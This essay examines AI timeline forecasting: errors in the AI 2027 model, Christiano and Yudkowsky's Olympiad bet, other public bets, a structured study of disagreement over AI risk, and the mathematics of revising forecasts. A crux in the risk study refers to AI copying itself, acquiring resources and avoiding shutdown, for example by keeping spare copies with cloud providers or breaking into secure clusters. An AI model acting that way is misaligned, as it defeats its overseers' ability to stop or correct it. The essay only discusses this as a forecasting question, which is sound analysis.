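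Correcting this bug alone pushed the median back by about nine months. Another critic, Peter Johnson, had also received $500 for finding problems. After the authors addressed everything he and titotal had found, and made a few smaller improvements of their own, the median moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. These figures are for the time-horizon method with Lifland's inputs.

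The whole shift was 27 months, three times the effect of the bug. The authors didn't say how much each of the other changes contributed, so readers can't tell how much of the remaining 18 months came from errors and how much from new judgements about the inputs.

It is also unclear how far Lifland's all-things-considered median should have moved. It was 2030, already later than the corrected model's median. In the December reply, the authors explained that he had set it later mostly because of factors the model left out. Fixing the bug didn't add those factors, so on that account his overall median should have moved later too. But in 2026 he recalled that he had been allowing for mistakes he hadn't found, in which case he had already counted some of the correction. He may well have been doing both, but he didn't publish the size of either allowance.

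### The dispute over acceleration

The authors rejected most of titotal's other criticisms, including the one about the accelerating curve. They said they should have given acceleration more than a 45% chance.

They gave two main reasons to expect growth to speed up. First, METR counts task length in human working time, so an AI that beat people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. A quantity that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite, so growth must speed up at some point if such an AI is possible. Second, very short tasks depend mostly on specialised knowledge, while very long ones depend more on planning and noticing mistakes. Those skills carry over from one task to another, so extending the horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 should take less progress than extending it from one minute to two.

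Both arguments make it plausible that the curve eventually bends, but a forecast for 2027 depends on when. Lifland himself guessed that substantial acceleration would begin once AI could handle tasks that take people weeks or months. Going from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's month and a half takes ten doublings, and seven of them come before tasks reach one working week. Lifland acknowledged that, by his own intuitions, the model's curve was too aggressive for short tasks compared with long ones.

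The authors had a better answer to the 15-nanosecond experiment. They think doublings become easier as tasks get longer, not simply as time passes, so someone who lowers the starting time horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, which shifts the whole curve later. This answer preserves the idea behind the curve, but it also means that users of the original code could get absurd results by changing one input without knowing they had to change another.

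The authors apologised for the publicised graph and disclosed that they had since found a bug in the code that drew it. They said the line predicted longer time horizons for 2025 than a typical simulation did, so new AI results would have looked like stronger support for early arrival if they had used the real model. They may be right about the direction of the error, but for months the public had been checking new results against a line that the model hadn't produced.

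They had no quarrel with the six curves, and said that section of the critique would have been at home on their own blog.

### Whether 2027 was still a serious possibility

Superhuman coders by the end of 2027 were still a serious possibility at 30%. The authors showed that early arrival remained possible in their model after they fixed the known bugs, and anyone who had been preparing for it still had good reason to.

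But the model's answer had changed a great deal. Its odds of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from 1.22 to 0.43, the same drop that evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1/3 would produce. Under the model, arrival by then was no longer more likely than not. A reader who heard only that the core conclusion had survived would have missed this.

The 30% also depends on the model's structure being sound, and titotal mainly disputed that structure. A more useful number for judging that objection is in Lifland's first reply, where he said that someone who was very confident that time horizons wouldn't accelerate by themselves, but who accepted the rest of the model, would still get more than a 10% chance by the end of 2027. That may be less than half of what the revised model gave. It also depends on the model's assumptions about AI speeding up research, which titotal doubted too. Without a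 published threshold for "serious", nobody can say whether titotal's objections, if correct, would refute the authors.

titotal left a gap of the same kind. The critique recommended plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty, without saying how likely superhuman coders were by 2027 or 2030. Lifland generally agreed with the advice but found it hard to apply. Spreading probability equally over the next thousand years is one kind of extreme uncertainty, and giving a little weight to the short timelines of people at AI companies is another, and the two call for very different plans. Even a rough range from titotal would have shown whether the two sides disagreed about what to do or mainly about how much the model deserved to be trusted.

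New measurements moved AI timelines earlier again during 2026, but those measurements don't settle the matter in the original model's favour, because its formula is still faulty.

### "Least bad" as a defence

In his first reply, Lifland called the model the "least bad" one available and challenged others to do better. In December, the authors expanded on this, arguing that people can't avoid decisions that depend on when AGI arrives. Law school costs a lot at the start and pays off over a whole career, so it makes less sense if AGI is near. A student who ignores the question is in effect assuming that AGI is far away. The authors thought the alternative to a model was "vibes", and that using both was better than using vibes alone.

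One commenter objected that a forecast isn't good just because the alternatives are worse. Another gave examples of formal models that had been worse than no model, including the economist Paul Samuelson's predictions that Soviet output would overtake America's. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thezvi agreed that a model has to reach some minimum quality before it is useful, but he thought this one did.

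"Least bad" is a good reply to anyone who would otherwise use a worse model, but it doesn't answer titotal, who advised against leaning heavily on any of them. Knowing that a model ranks first doesn't tell a reader how much weight to give it. A reader who thought there was a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 before seeing the model still wouldn't know how far to move from that estimate.

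| Weight she gives the model | Her credence with the original 55% | Her credence with the corrected 30% |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 21% | 15% |
| Three quarters | 44% | 25% |

If she gives the model a quarter of the weight, all the corrections together shift her forecast by only six points. How much she trusts the model matters at least as much as whether its errors have been corrected.

For the model to deserve more weight, the authors needed to show that it did something well, such as reproducing past data or beating a simpler method on near-term predictions. In April 2025 they had little such evidence. They later admitted that they hadn't tested the backcast before publishing, and that the corrected accelerating curve fitted the past so well partly by luck. Publishing the model was still worthwhile because other people could then find what was wrong with it, but that didn't give readers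 a reason to believe it.

### Whether the model only restated its authors' intuitions

Some readers doubted that the model added anything to its authors' opinions. One commenter suspected that the authors had adjusted the technical details until the results matched what they already believed. The commenter took those beliefs seriously because the authors had a good record of predicting AI, but considered them a different kind of evidence from straightforwardly extrapolating a trend. A more sympathetic reader thought the authors had used the model to check that their views didn't conflict badly with known trends, not to form those views.

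The second method's results seem to depend heavily on its inputs. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, forecasters at FutureSearch, working independently, endorsed the method and used it themselves, but their median was January 2032. Lifland had got December 2028 from the same method, and Jurkovic had got 2027. FutureSearch's date was three to five years later because its forecasters estimated the parts of the calculation differently.

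Lifland replied that he had tried not to tune the inputs to fit his beliefs, though he had probably done so to some extent. He agreed that so many adjustable inputs were a reason to distrust the result. But he also said the modelling had changed his and Kokotajlo's minds. Kokotajlo had moved his median to 2028 in significant part because of it, and Lifland's timelines had become shorter and then somewhat longer.

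That is a fair answer to the strongest version of the complaint, since a model that only reflected its authors' opinions couldn't have changed them. But the model still isn't an independent source, so someone who has already moved towards Lifland's forecast should move very little further when his model gives a similar result.

The authors could have avoided some of this criticism by warning clearly in April that the forecast relied on intuition. Lifland said he hadn't considered a warning at the time, perhaps because it seemed obvious to him that any such forecast relies on intuition. When commenters suggested one in June, he hesitated because he worried that people outside the field would conclude that the forecast was useless. He admitted that this might be motivated reasoning. One commenter replied that omitting the warning also invited takedowns like titotal's, which could damage the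 forecast's reputation more. In December the authors added a notice that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", but most of its readers had probably already seen the forecast without it.

### Writing the reply

Much of the useful work happened before titotal published the critique. titotal spent weeks asking the authors about the graph. Lifland read the critique for factual errors, compared the graph with real simulations, and agreed that it didn't represent them. Even so, titotal wrongly accused the authors of omitting an important input from their write-up, then corrected the accusation and apologised when they pointed to the table containing that input. Showing the other side a draft won't catch every mistake, but it means fewer reach the public argument.

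thezvi praised this cooperation but objected to titotal calling the model "bad" in the title, which reached many people who would never read the details. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, defended the title as an efficient way to tell a wider audience that the model didn't deserve its prestige. It may have done that, but "bad" gave those readers no idea how far to change their forecasts, and in June nobody had calculated that.

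The economist Tyler Cowen took the episode as evidence that forecasts like this need traditional peer review. thezvi replied that this *was* peer review, and that it had worked. He has a point, since a stranger with access to the code exposed a serious bug within about two months. However, titotal had intended to ignore the forecast until it reached millions of people. Reviewers like titotal will mostly choose famous forecasts, so forecasters whose work is obscure should probably pay somebody to check it.

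In December, the AI Futures Project set out titotal's criticisms and answered them one at a time, agreeing with several. This made it easy to see what the authors had conceded and what they still disputed. But they opened by saying they disagreed with most of the criticisms, and a count like that is misleading when one accepted criticism moves the median by nine months and several rejected ones would hardly move it. thezvi suggested that modellers should have to defend a choice only if it affects the outcome. By that standard, a reply should start with the criticisms that would change the forecast most, whether or not the authors accept them.

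Re-running the model after each correction is the only reliable way to find out which criticisms change the forecast. The AI 2027 authors did this for the bug but lumped the other changes together. Corrections can also interact, so making two of them can move the date by more or less than the sum of their separate effects. A complete reply would give the median date after each correction alone and after all of them together.

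After the unannounced update in the spring, Lifland and Jurkovic improved their record-keeping by dating their changes to the forecast. For example, they had originally written that changing the highest achievable RE-Bench score "doesn't change the forecast much". titotal pointed out that this held only for the narrow range they had tried, and that with a low enough ceiling, AI would never reach the required score. Lifland and Jurkovic added "within this range" and dated the edit. A copy of the original write-up, *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, still lacks the qualification. Forecasters who post their work in several places should correct every copy, or at least link each to the corrected version.

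Readers waited about six months to learn how the corrections affected the forecast. A long delay is understandable when a small team is also building a new model, but the team could have listed the errors it accepted in June, said that the effect on the median was unknown, and promised a date for the new calculation. Readers would then have known not to rely on the old median while they waited.

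## Agreeing in advance what would change each side's mind

The argument over whether superhuman coders by 2027 were still a serious possibility had no agreed way to end, because nobody had said beforehand what evidence would rule them out. Forecasters who expect to be challenged can commit themselves before the answer is known by publishing a rule for updating their forecasts, betting against a critic, or designing a test with one.

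### How to commit

To write an update rule, a forecaster names an event that people will be able to check, gives the probability that it will happen, and says what her forecast will be if it does and if it doesn't. Suppose she puts the probability of AGI by 2035 at 60%, and the probability that an AI will complete month-long research projects unaided by the end of 2028 at 40%. If success would raise her AGI forecast to 75%, failure must lower it to 50%, because 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 50% equals her current 60%. If she says that failure wouldn't change her forecast, she is planning to count only the evidence that supports it.

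To bet on a forecast, a forecaster needs a critic who gives the event a different probability. If she gives it 40% and he gives it 20%, he can sell her a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if the event happens. She thinks the ticket is worth $40 and he thinks it is worth $20, so each expects to gain $10. They have to agree on exact terms before they bet, which makes it harder for either to redefine the event later.

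Adversarial collaboration takes more work. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe it as scientists who disagree designing decisive tests together. In an early example from 2001, the psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman disagreed about why people make certain errors in judging probability. They agreed on experiments that would distinguish between their explanations and ran them with Barbara Mellers as arbiter.

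### The Olympiad forecasts

In November 2021 Yudkowsky was debating the future of AI with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and they looked for a disagreement that would resolve soon. They found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for some of the world's best school-age mathematicians. They staked their credibility rather than money, and Christiano recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%.

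Christiano also said how he would update if an AI won gold. He might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He might also raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, meaning that AI goes very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

The first of these changes would double his odds, from 1/3 to 2/3. He didn't say what he would do if no AI won gold, but his numbers, including an 8% chance of gold, imply that his 25% would have to fall to 23.7% and his 30% for a hard takeoff to 28.3%. Drops that small are easy to skip, but a forecaster who skips a dozen of them will end up with a forecast that is noticeably too high.

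He also listed in advance the results that wouldn't count, because the same list would have sounded like an excuse after the event. He gave an AI about a 20% chance of winning only silver or bronze, and said neither would change his mind. He thought even a gold would reveal little about whether trends can be extrapolated, since this area had hardly any trend, or about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, since few people had invested in theorem proving.

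### Scoring in bits

Christiano scored the disagreement by comparing the probabilities that he and Yudkowsky had given to the actual outcome. The score is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio, so one bit means one forecaster gave the outcome twice the probability the other did.

If an AI won gold: log₂(16/8) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky

If none did: log₂(92/84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano

The scores are lopsided because both men expected no gold, and Christiano was only slightly more confident of that. They could have bet money to the same effect by each putting $1,000 into a pot and dividing it in proportion to the probability each had given to the actual outcome. A gold would have left Yudkowsky with $1,333 and Christiano with $667. With no gold, Christiano would have had $1,045 and Yudkowsky $955.

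Neither could expect to gain much. If 16% was the right probability, Yudkowsky would gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits, on average. If 8% was right, Christiano would gain about 0.04 bits on average. They would have needed 20 to 25 independent questions like this one before the better forecaster could expect to be one bit ahead. Christiano admitted that such updates are slow and wished they had a bigger portfolio of bets.

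He also suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than one bit of credit for a gold, and asked him to raise his probability in advance if so. At 32%, Yudkowsky would have gained two bits if an AI won gold and lost 0.44 bits if none did. He stayed at 16%, which limited his credit for a gold to one bit.

Christiano originally wrote that someone who had trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight after a gold. A commenter thought 1.05 times was closer, because neither man had put much effort into the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved the advice to a footnote. One bit is the correct score for the two probabilities, but it is much weaker evidence about the men's general theories of AI, because each man had produced his probability in a few hours, in a field where Christiano had never worked.

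### What the gold medals changed

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. A play-money prediction market on the question resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation, so Yudkowsky earned his bit.

The forecasts grew out of the IMO Grand Challenge, a public contest to build an AI that wins gold. The contest required the winning AI to be open source before the first day of the Olympiad. When Yudkowsky gave his 16% forecast, he called that requirement foolish and said the figure was for the technical capability. If he had kept the requirement in his forecast, two unreleased company models would not have counted.

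Yudkowsky beat Christiano, but 16% was still low for something that happened. A forecast of 50% would have beaten his by 1.6 bits, more than his lead over Christiano. One commenter had said 30%, and the prediction market was at 58% when an early trader found it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's side believed that most people working in deep learning would go above 16%. That made Christiano uneasy about the bet, with good reason, because a prediction shared by people who reject Yudkowsky's theories gives those theories little support. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected the first AI gold in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, which were also too late.

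Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the medals revealed little about progress. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates Olympiad problems for difficulty. He rated the five solved problems 25 or less and the unsolved one 50, a rating he had given only two other problems since 2000. A Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 that May, and Google's specialised AlphaProof system had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The 2025 exam had no problems rated between 25 and 50, where a new ability might have shown. Epoch AI did think the models had become more reliable, since each had a single attempt and wrote five proofs without a logical gap.

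Christiano had expected this kind of luck. He gave an AI winning gold twice the probability of an AI solving the hardest problem, because he thought one of the four contests would probably suit machines. By his rule, the hardest problem in 2025 was the combinatorics problem that both models failed.

However, Epoch AI asked what people learned in July 2025, while Christiano's rule measured the change from early 2022. Much of the news had arrived between those dates. In April 2024, for example, researchers reported a system that outscored the average human gold medallist on a set of Olympiad geometry problems.

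Suppose results like that had already raised Christiano's probability of a gold to 50%, and affected his 2040 forecast only by making a gold more likely. His credence for 2040 should then have been about 32%, halfway between 23.7% and 40%, and the medal itself should have added only eight points. Adding the full 15 points in July would have counted the earlier results twice. But a forecaster who leaves her forecast unchanged because the medal didn't surprise her should check that she had already raised it beforehand.

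### A bet on seven milestones

In April 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. Some people worried about AI were claiming a more than 30% chance that it would reach extremely dangerous levels of capability within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu thought this was strongly overstated and offered a bet, which two people accepted.

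Under the terms in Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu would win an even-odds bet if no more than one of seven things happened before 2026. Four were test results: high scores on sets of exam questions, mathematics problems and programming problems, and an Olympiad gold medal. The others were a very large training run (for instance, one using hardware that would cost $1 billion to rent), a robot that could wash dishes and put them away as fast as a person, and a Tesla that drove itself 100,000 miles for each major mistake.

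Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, both more than two years before the deadline. Barnett explained on Manifold that his timelines had been too long. He had also chosen the milestones carelessly, without noticing that past trends implied he would lose unless progress slowed a lot.

His second reason weakens the bet as evidence for the claim he had attacked, because someone who expected AGI in 2060 could have bet against him and won. Suppose a reader gave that claim a 30% chance of being true, and that AI would pass at least two milestones in 95% of cases where it is true. If AI would pass them in only 20% of cases where the claim is false, seeing that happen should raise her estimate to 67%. If existing trends would have carried AI past them 70% of the time anyway, her estimate should rise only to 37%. Barnett's account of the trends suggests a figure closer to 37%.

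Three years later, a reader pointed out that AI had passed the bet's benchmark and mathematics tests but had not yet met its milestones for a dishwashing robot and a self-driving Tesla. The milestones AI had met were the ones furthest from ordinary work. To distinguish short AGI timelines from long ones, the bet needed milestones that AI would usually miss if AGI were decades away.

Barnett later moved toward the view he had bet against, but did not fully adopt it. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes a later debate in which he argued for a shorter timeline than Ege Erdil, a colleague at Epoch AI. Barnett's median estimate for when AI would push US economic growth above 5% a year was 2035 to 2040, while Erdil's was 2055 to 2060.

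### When the winner can't spend the money

Someone who thinks AI will soon kill everyone has no reason to accept an ordinary bet on it, because she could never collect her winnings. The usual solution is for the sceptic to pay her up front. If AI hasn't killed everyone by the deadline, she pays back a larger sum.

*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us* records a bet of this kind. One commenter rightly objected that the worried side was tying up twice the sum it received, plus extra as collateral, just to get that sum to PauseAI, a campaign group, sooner. Suppose the bet pays the worried side €10,000 now and requires it to pay back €20,000 in three years. Ignoring interest, those terms are attractive to anyone who puts the chance of extinction within that time above 50%.

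But a bank loan wouldn't have to be repaid after extinction either. Someone who could borrow €10,000 at 10% a year would owe about €13,300 after three years, and should prefer the loan to the bet however worried she is. Another commenter asked about cheaper loans and was told that only loans backed by cryptocurrency were available, at about 10% and with no guarantee that the rate would stay below 15%. The terms of such a bet therefore depend on the worried person's access to credit as well as how likely she thinks extinction is, and an outsider can't tell how much each one matters.

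Yudkowsky and Christiano had run into a milder version of this problem. Yudkowsky had suggested that Christiano's view implied a higher probability than his own that the world economy would double within four years at some point before AI ended the world. Christiano was happy to bet on it, but he noticed that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was visibly about to end, when the winnings would be of little use to him.

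Long bets are unattractive to sceptics as well. The trader who found the Olympiad market at 58% thought it was badly overpriced and bet it down to 40%, but complained that the money would be locked up for years. Scoring in bits avoids the problem of payment because forecasters stake their credibility instead of money, but the questions still have to resolve soon enough for people to use the answers.

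### Eight weeks of structured argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament found that AI experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about whether AI would wipe out humanity, and that discussion hardly changed either group's views. In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with fewer people and much more structure. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this second attempt. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in 2025.

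The participants were 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and others who knew the field. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

1. The participants gave a first forecast, and the sceptics read the main arguments for concern.
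2. Both groups explained their forecasts and argued about them on a private forum. Moderators stepped in when the tone became combative.
3. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with somebody from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change at least one side's mind.
4. From about 250 suggestions, the organisers turned 33 into questions for ten-minute forecasts and gave four questions about an hour each. Participants said how likely each event was by 2030, in most cases, and what they would think about catastrophe if it happened.

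After eight weeks, the median sceptic's forecast had risen from 0.10% to 0.12% and the median concerned participant's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

The groups understood each other fairly well. In a survey at the end, each group described the other's best arguments much as the other group did. A few participants still felt misunderstood, and the authors acknowledge that a deeper understanding might take longer than eight weeks. But the sceptics put in a median of 80 hours and the concerned group 31, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain the result.

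### What the best crux could achieve

The most promising crux was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a controlled setting. The table shows how the answer would affect the forecasts of one fairly typical pair, identified by their aliases from the study.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
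|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 22%, and weighting the two possible gaps by that probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points. The current gap is nearly 23 points, so the best crux in the study would be expected to close one point of it, or roughly 5%.

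Even that point depends on whose probability is used. If we use Yael's own 31.5%, Yael's average forecast afterwards must be 22.9%, the same as now, because anyone who expects to lower their forecast later should lower it now. If we use Blake's 15%, Yael's forecast falls by nearly two points on average. So the two could agree that this was their best crux while only Blake expected it to bring their forecasts closer together.

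The sceptics' forecasts were so low that a large increase had to be unlikely. Someone at 0.1% can't give more than a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%, because 10% of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. A positive finding from METR would have raised the median sceptic's forecast tenfold, to 1%, but the median sceptic gave that finding only a 1% chance.

For both groups, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's version asked whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano, would say they had halved their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned forecast would fall from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic's forecast wouldn't change. One sceptic said these researchers seemed to think very differently, so if they weren't persuasive now, there was no obvious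 reason to follow them later. Most participants expected the researchers not to change their minds, and that outcome would make the concerned group more worried, so this question was more likely to widen the gap than to narrow it.

In other cases, participants couldn't agree what an event would mean. The concerned group gave a 43% chance, and the sceptics 2%, to the world economy growing by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Despite that gap, the question was a poor crux, because ten participants would have become more worried if it happened, eight less worried, and four wouldn't have changed. Some thought such growth would show how powerful AI had become, and others thought it would show that people had managed to control it. Several questions that get a lot of attention, such as whether US growth would average 4% up to 2030, made no difference to the median person on either side.

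### Disagreements that outlast the test

Rosenberg and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to questions that nobody can settle by 2030. Both groups thought AI would very probably exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups gave similar chances, 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives miserable within the next thousand years.

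The two groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. The sceptics wanted demonstrations and started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group was more willing to follow an argument through several theoretical steps. The authors accept that they may have missed better cruxes, and they didn't ask what participants would think if several surprising things happened together. Still, a single event by 2030 seems unlikely to do much to narrow a disagreement about what counts as evidence.

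Most of the crux questions have deadlines in 2030, so "no" answers are still years away. The wording of the METR question could cause trouble before then. One reader asked whether "avoiding being deactivated" meant that an AI could keep spare copies running with several cloud providers, or that it could break into secure computing clusters, which is far harder. If an AI manages only the easier version, the two sides may disagree about whether the crux has resolved. People who write cruxes should define them as carefully as if they had money on the result.

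Judging adversarial collaboration only by how far people changed their minds would be unfair. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2026), about 34% of the 29 scholars interviewed reported some change in belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Their projects more often gave both sides a better understanding of the problem than produced a winner. These figures probably make the method look better than it is, because all 29 scholars had finished their projects, and people who quit might have been less positive.

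Opponents may also agree only on tests that don't matter much to either of them. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, part of an adversarial collaboration between theories of consciousness, warns that a test on which every theory makes a prediction may concern something peripheral to all of them. The Olympiad forecasts had this weakness, because the clear test Christiano and Yudkowsky found was a school mathematics contest, while their disagreement was about how the arrival of advanced AI would go.

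Opponents who can't find a good test of their disagreement can still identify decisions that don't depend on who is right. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will transform the world within a decade. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* predicts gradual change like that brought by earlier inventions. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explained why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find. Yet in November 2025, writers from both sides signed Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that alignment is unsolved, and they supported independent audits, more openness from developers and keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own.

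Some sceptics in the 2023 study held a similar view. One thought a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity justified the same policies as a 25% chance.

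## Revising a forecast many times

Christiano said in advance how his forecasts would change if an AI won Olympiad gold, and his numbers also determined how far he had to move if no AI won one. The same arithmetic applies to every revision, announced or not. A forecaster's credence today must equal the average of the credences she might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is.

### Making foreseeable revisions now

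Suppose METR will publish new measurements next month. Our forecaster gives AGI by the end of 2035 a 60% chance. She thinks there is a 70% chance that the measurements will raise her forecast to 70%, and a 30% chance that they will lower it to 50%. Her expected forecast next month is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 50% = 64%, so she should say 64% now. If she stays at 60% until the report comes out, she is publishing a number she already thinks is too low.

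You can sometimes predict the direction of your next revision, although people may shorten the rule to say you shouldn't be able to. Once our forecaster has moved to 64%, she will probably go up six points next month, but she could instead fall 14. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes cancel out.

The rule also assumes that she will respond sensibly to what she learns. If she expects to reach 80% only because she is about to join a company where everyone expects AGI soon, she has no reason to move to 80% today.

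In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described why people find the rule hard to follow. Abstract arguments about future AI can seem sound without feeling real. Then a system like GPT-4 appears, and people become much more worried, even if it does roughly what they had predicted. Carlsmith argued that anyone who expects to be more worried once they see advanced AI should be more worried already.

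In November 2026 thezvi made a similar complaint about the forecasters who shortened their timelines after METR's report on Anthropic. He asked what they had expected to read in such a report, and said they should have made many of these updates months earlier. Lifland had just moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

A jump that large doesn't break the rule if the news was truly unexpected. Before the report, Kokotajlo gave the superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In his version of the group's model, a speed-up as large as the one the group inferred from METR's estimate had less than a 4% chance. If he accepted 4% as the chance of that finding, and it raised his credence from 50% to 90%, the rule requires his average credence after any other finding to be about 48%, since 0.04 × 90% + 0.96 × 48.3% = 50%. Any other finding would have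 lowered his credence by less than two points on average, which hardly anyone would have noticed.

thezvi's complaint is really about the 4%. He thought the companies' statements had already made a large speed-up likely, and a forecaster who agreed with him should have updated their forecast before the report came out.

### How much movement is too much

The rule also limits how much a forecaster should expect her credence to move in total. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned this into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). They square each change in a credence and add up the squares. For a yes-or-no event that eventually resolves, the expected total is p(1 − p), where p is the starting credence. If the starting credence is 50%, the expected total is 0.25.

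The proof is short. If a revision averages zero, its expected square equals the expected increase in the square of the credence:

expected (new − old)² = expected new² − old²

When you add this up over all the revisions, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the expected square of the final credence minus p². The final credence is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so squaring it changes nothing, and its expected value is p. The total is therefore p − p², or p(1 − p).

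Forecasters can use the test before a question resolves. On average, the movement so far should equal the fall in p(1 − p), because a credence should move only as much as the forecaster learns.

| How the credence moves | Total squared movement | Fall in p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 50%, then jumps to 100% when the event happens | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Climbs from 50% to 100% in ten steps of 5 points | 0.025 | 0.25 |
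| Swings between 40% and 60% seven times, with no outcome yet | 0.28 | 0 |

The forecaster in the second row moves too little at a time. After three or four steps up, anybody could guess the next one, so she should have taken it earlier. The forecaster in the third row moves too much, treating every report as important and ending up no more certain than when she started. The first row matches the expected total exactly, but that forecaster may still have ignored a year of useful news, because the test can only detect revisions of the wrong size.

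The result from a single question is weak evidence. If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and it happens overnight, her movement is 0.81 against an expected 0.09, but this should happen with one in ten such forecasts. The test needs an average over many questions, which election forecasters can get much sooner than AGI forecasters.

### Why a median date can keep slipping

A forecaster may be perfectly following the rule that her revisions should not be predictable, even if her median date moves a year later every year.

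Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening each year if it hasn't happened already. The chance that it will have happened reaches 50% after about 6.6 years, so the median forecast is a date 6.6 years away. If a year passes without the event, the median is still 6.6 years away, so the forecast date is now a year later. The date will keep moving later until the event happens, even if the forecaster is right about the 10%.

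Her credence for a fixed deadline doesn't behave like this. At the start, she gives the event a 41% chance of happening within five years. If the first year passes without it, four years remain, and she lowers that to 34%. If the event happens in the first year, her credence becomes 100%. The two cases average out to where she started:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.34 ≈ 0.41

The mean date follows the rule too. If we count arrivals at the end of each year, the mean is ten years away. After a year without the event, it is 11 years from the start, so its expected value after one year is 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 1 = 10. The same calculation for the median gives 6.9 years instead of 6.6, because the median doesn't depend on how early the early arrivals are. A critic checking a forecaster for predictable revisions should therefore look at her probabilities for fixed dates.

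The size of a slip is still informative. If the yearly chance of an event is constant or rising, the passing of time alone can't move the median later by more than a year per year. The median can slip faster if the yearly chance falls over time, as when someone thinks AGI will come either very soon or not for decades. Kokotajlo's median went from 2027 in January 2025 to December 2030 a year later. Something other than waiting must explain most of that slip of about three and a half years.

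### What moved Kokotajlo and Lifland

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published an unusually complete history of both men's median dates for AGI. The April 2026 row below applies the shift of about a year and a half that the project reported that month.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Unknown |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Unknown |
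| November 2020 | 2030 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The early dates are less reliable than they look, because the definitions changed. In 2018 Kokotajlo told Metaculus that there was a 30% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, and the group guessed that his median might have been about 2070. Assuming a constant yearly chance would put it at about 2061. His 2030 date from November 2020 was for a "point of no return", and a later one was for AI that could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. So the largest drop in his record, 20 years during 2020, compares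 a reconstructed median for one milestone with a stated median for another. Lifland's 2060 date was for transformative AI and came from Karnofsky's published probabilities.

Events clearly caused some of the later moves. Lifland went from 2060 to 2050 after he and other forecasters badly underestimated AI progress on two sets of test questions. In late 2024 AI scored higher than he would have guessed on RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks, which contributed to his move to 2032.

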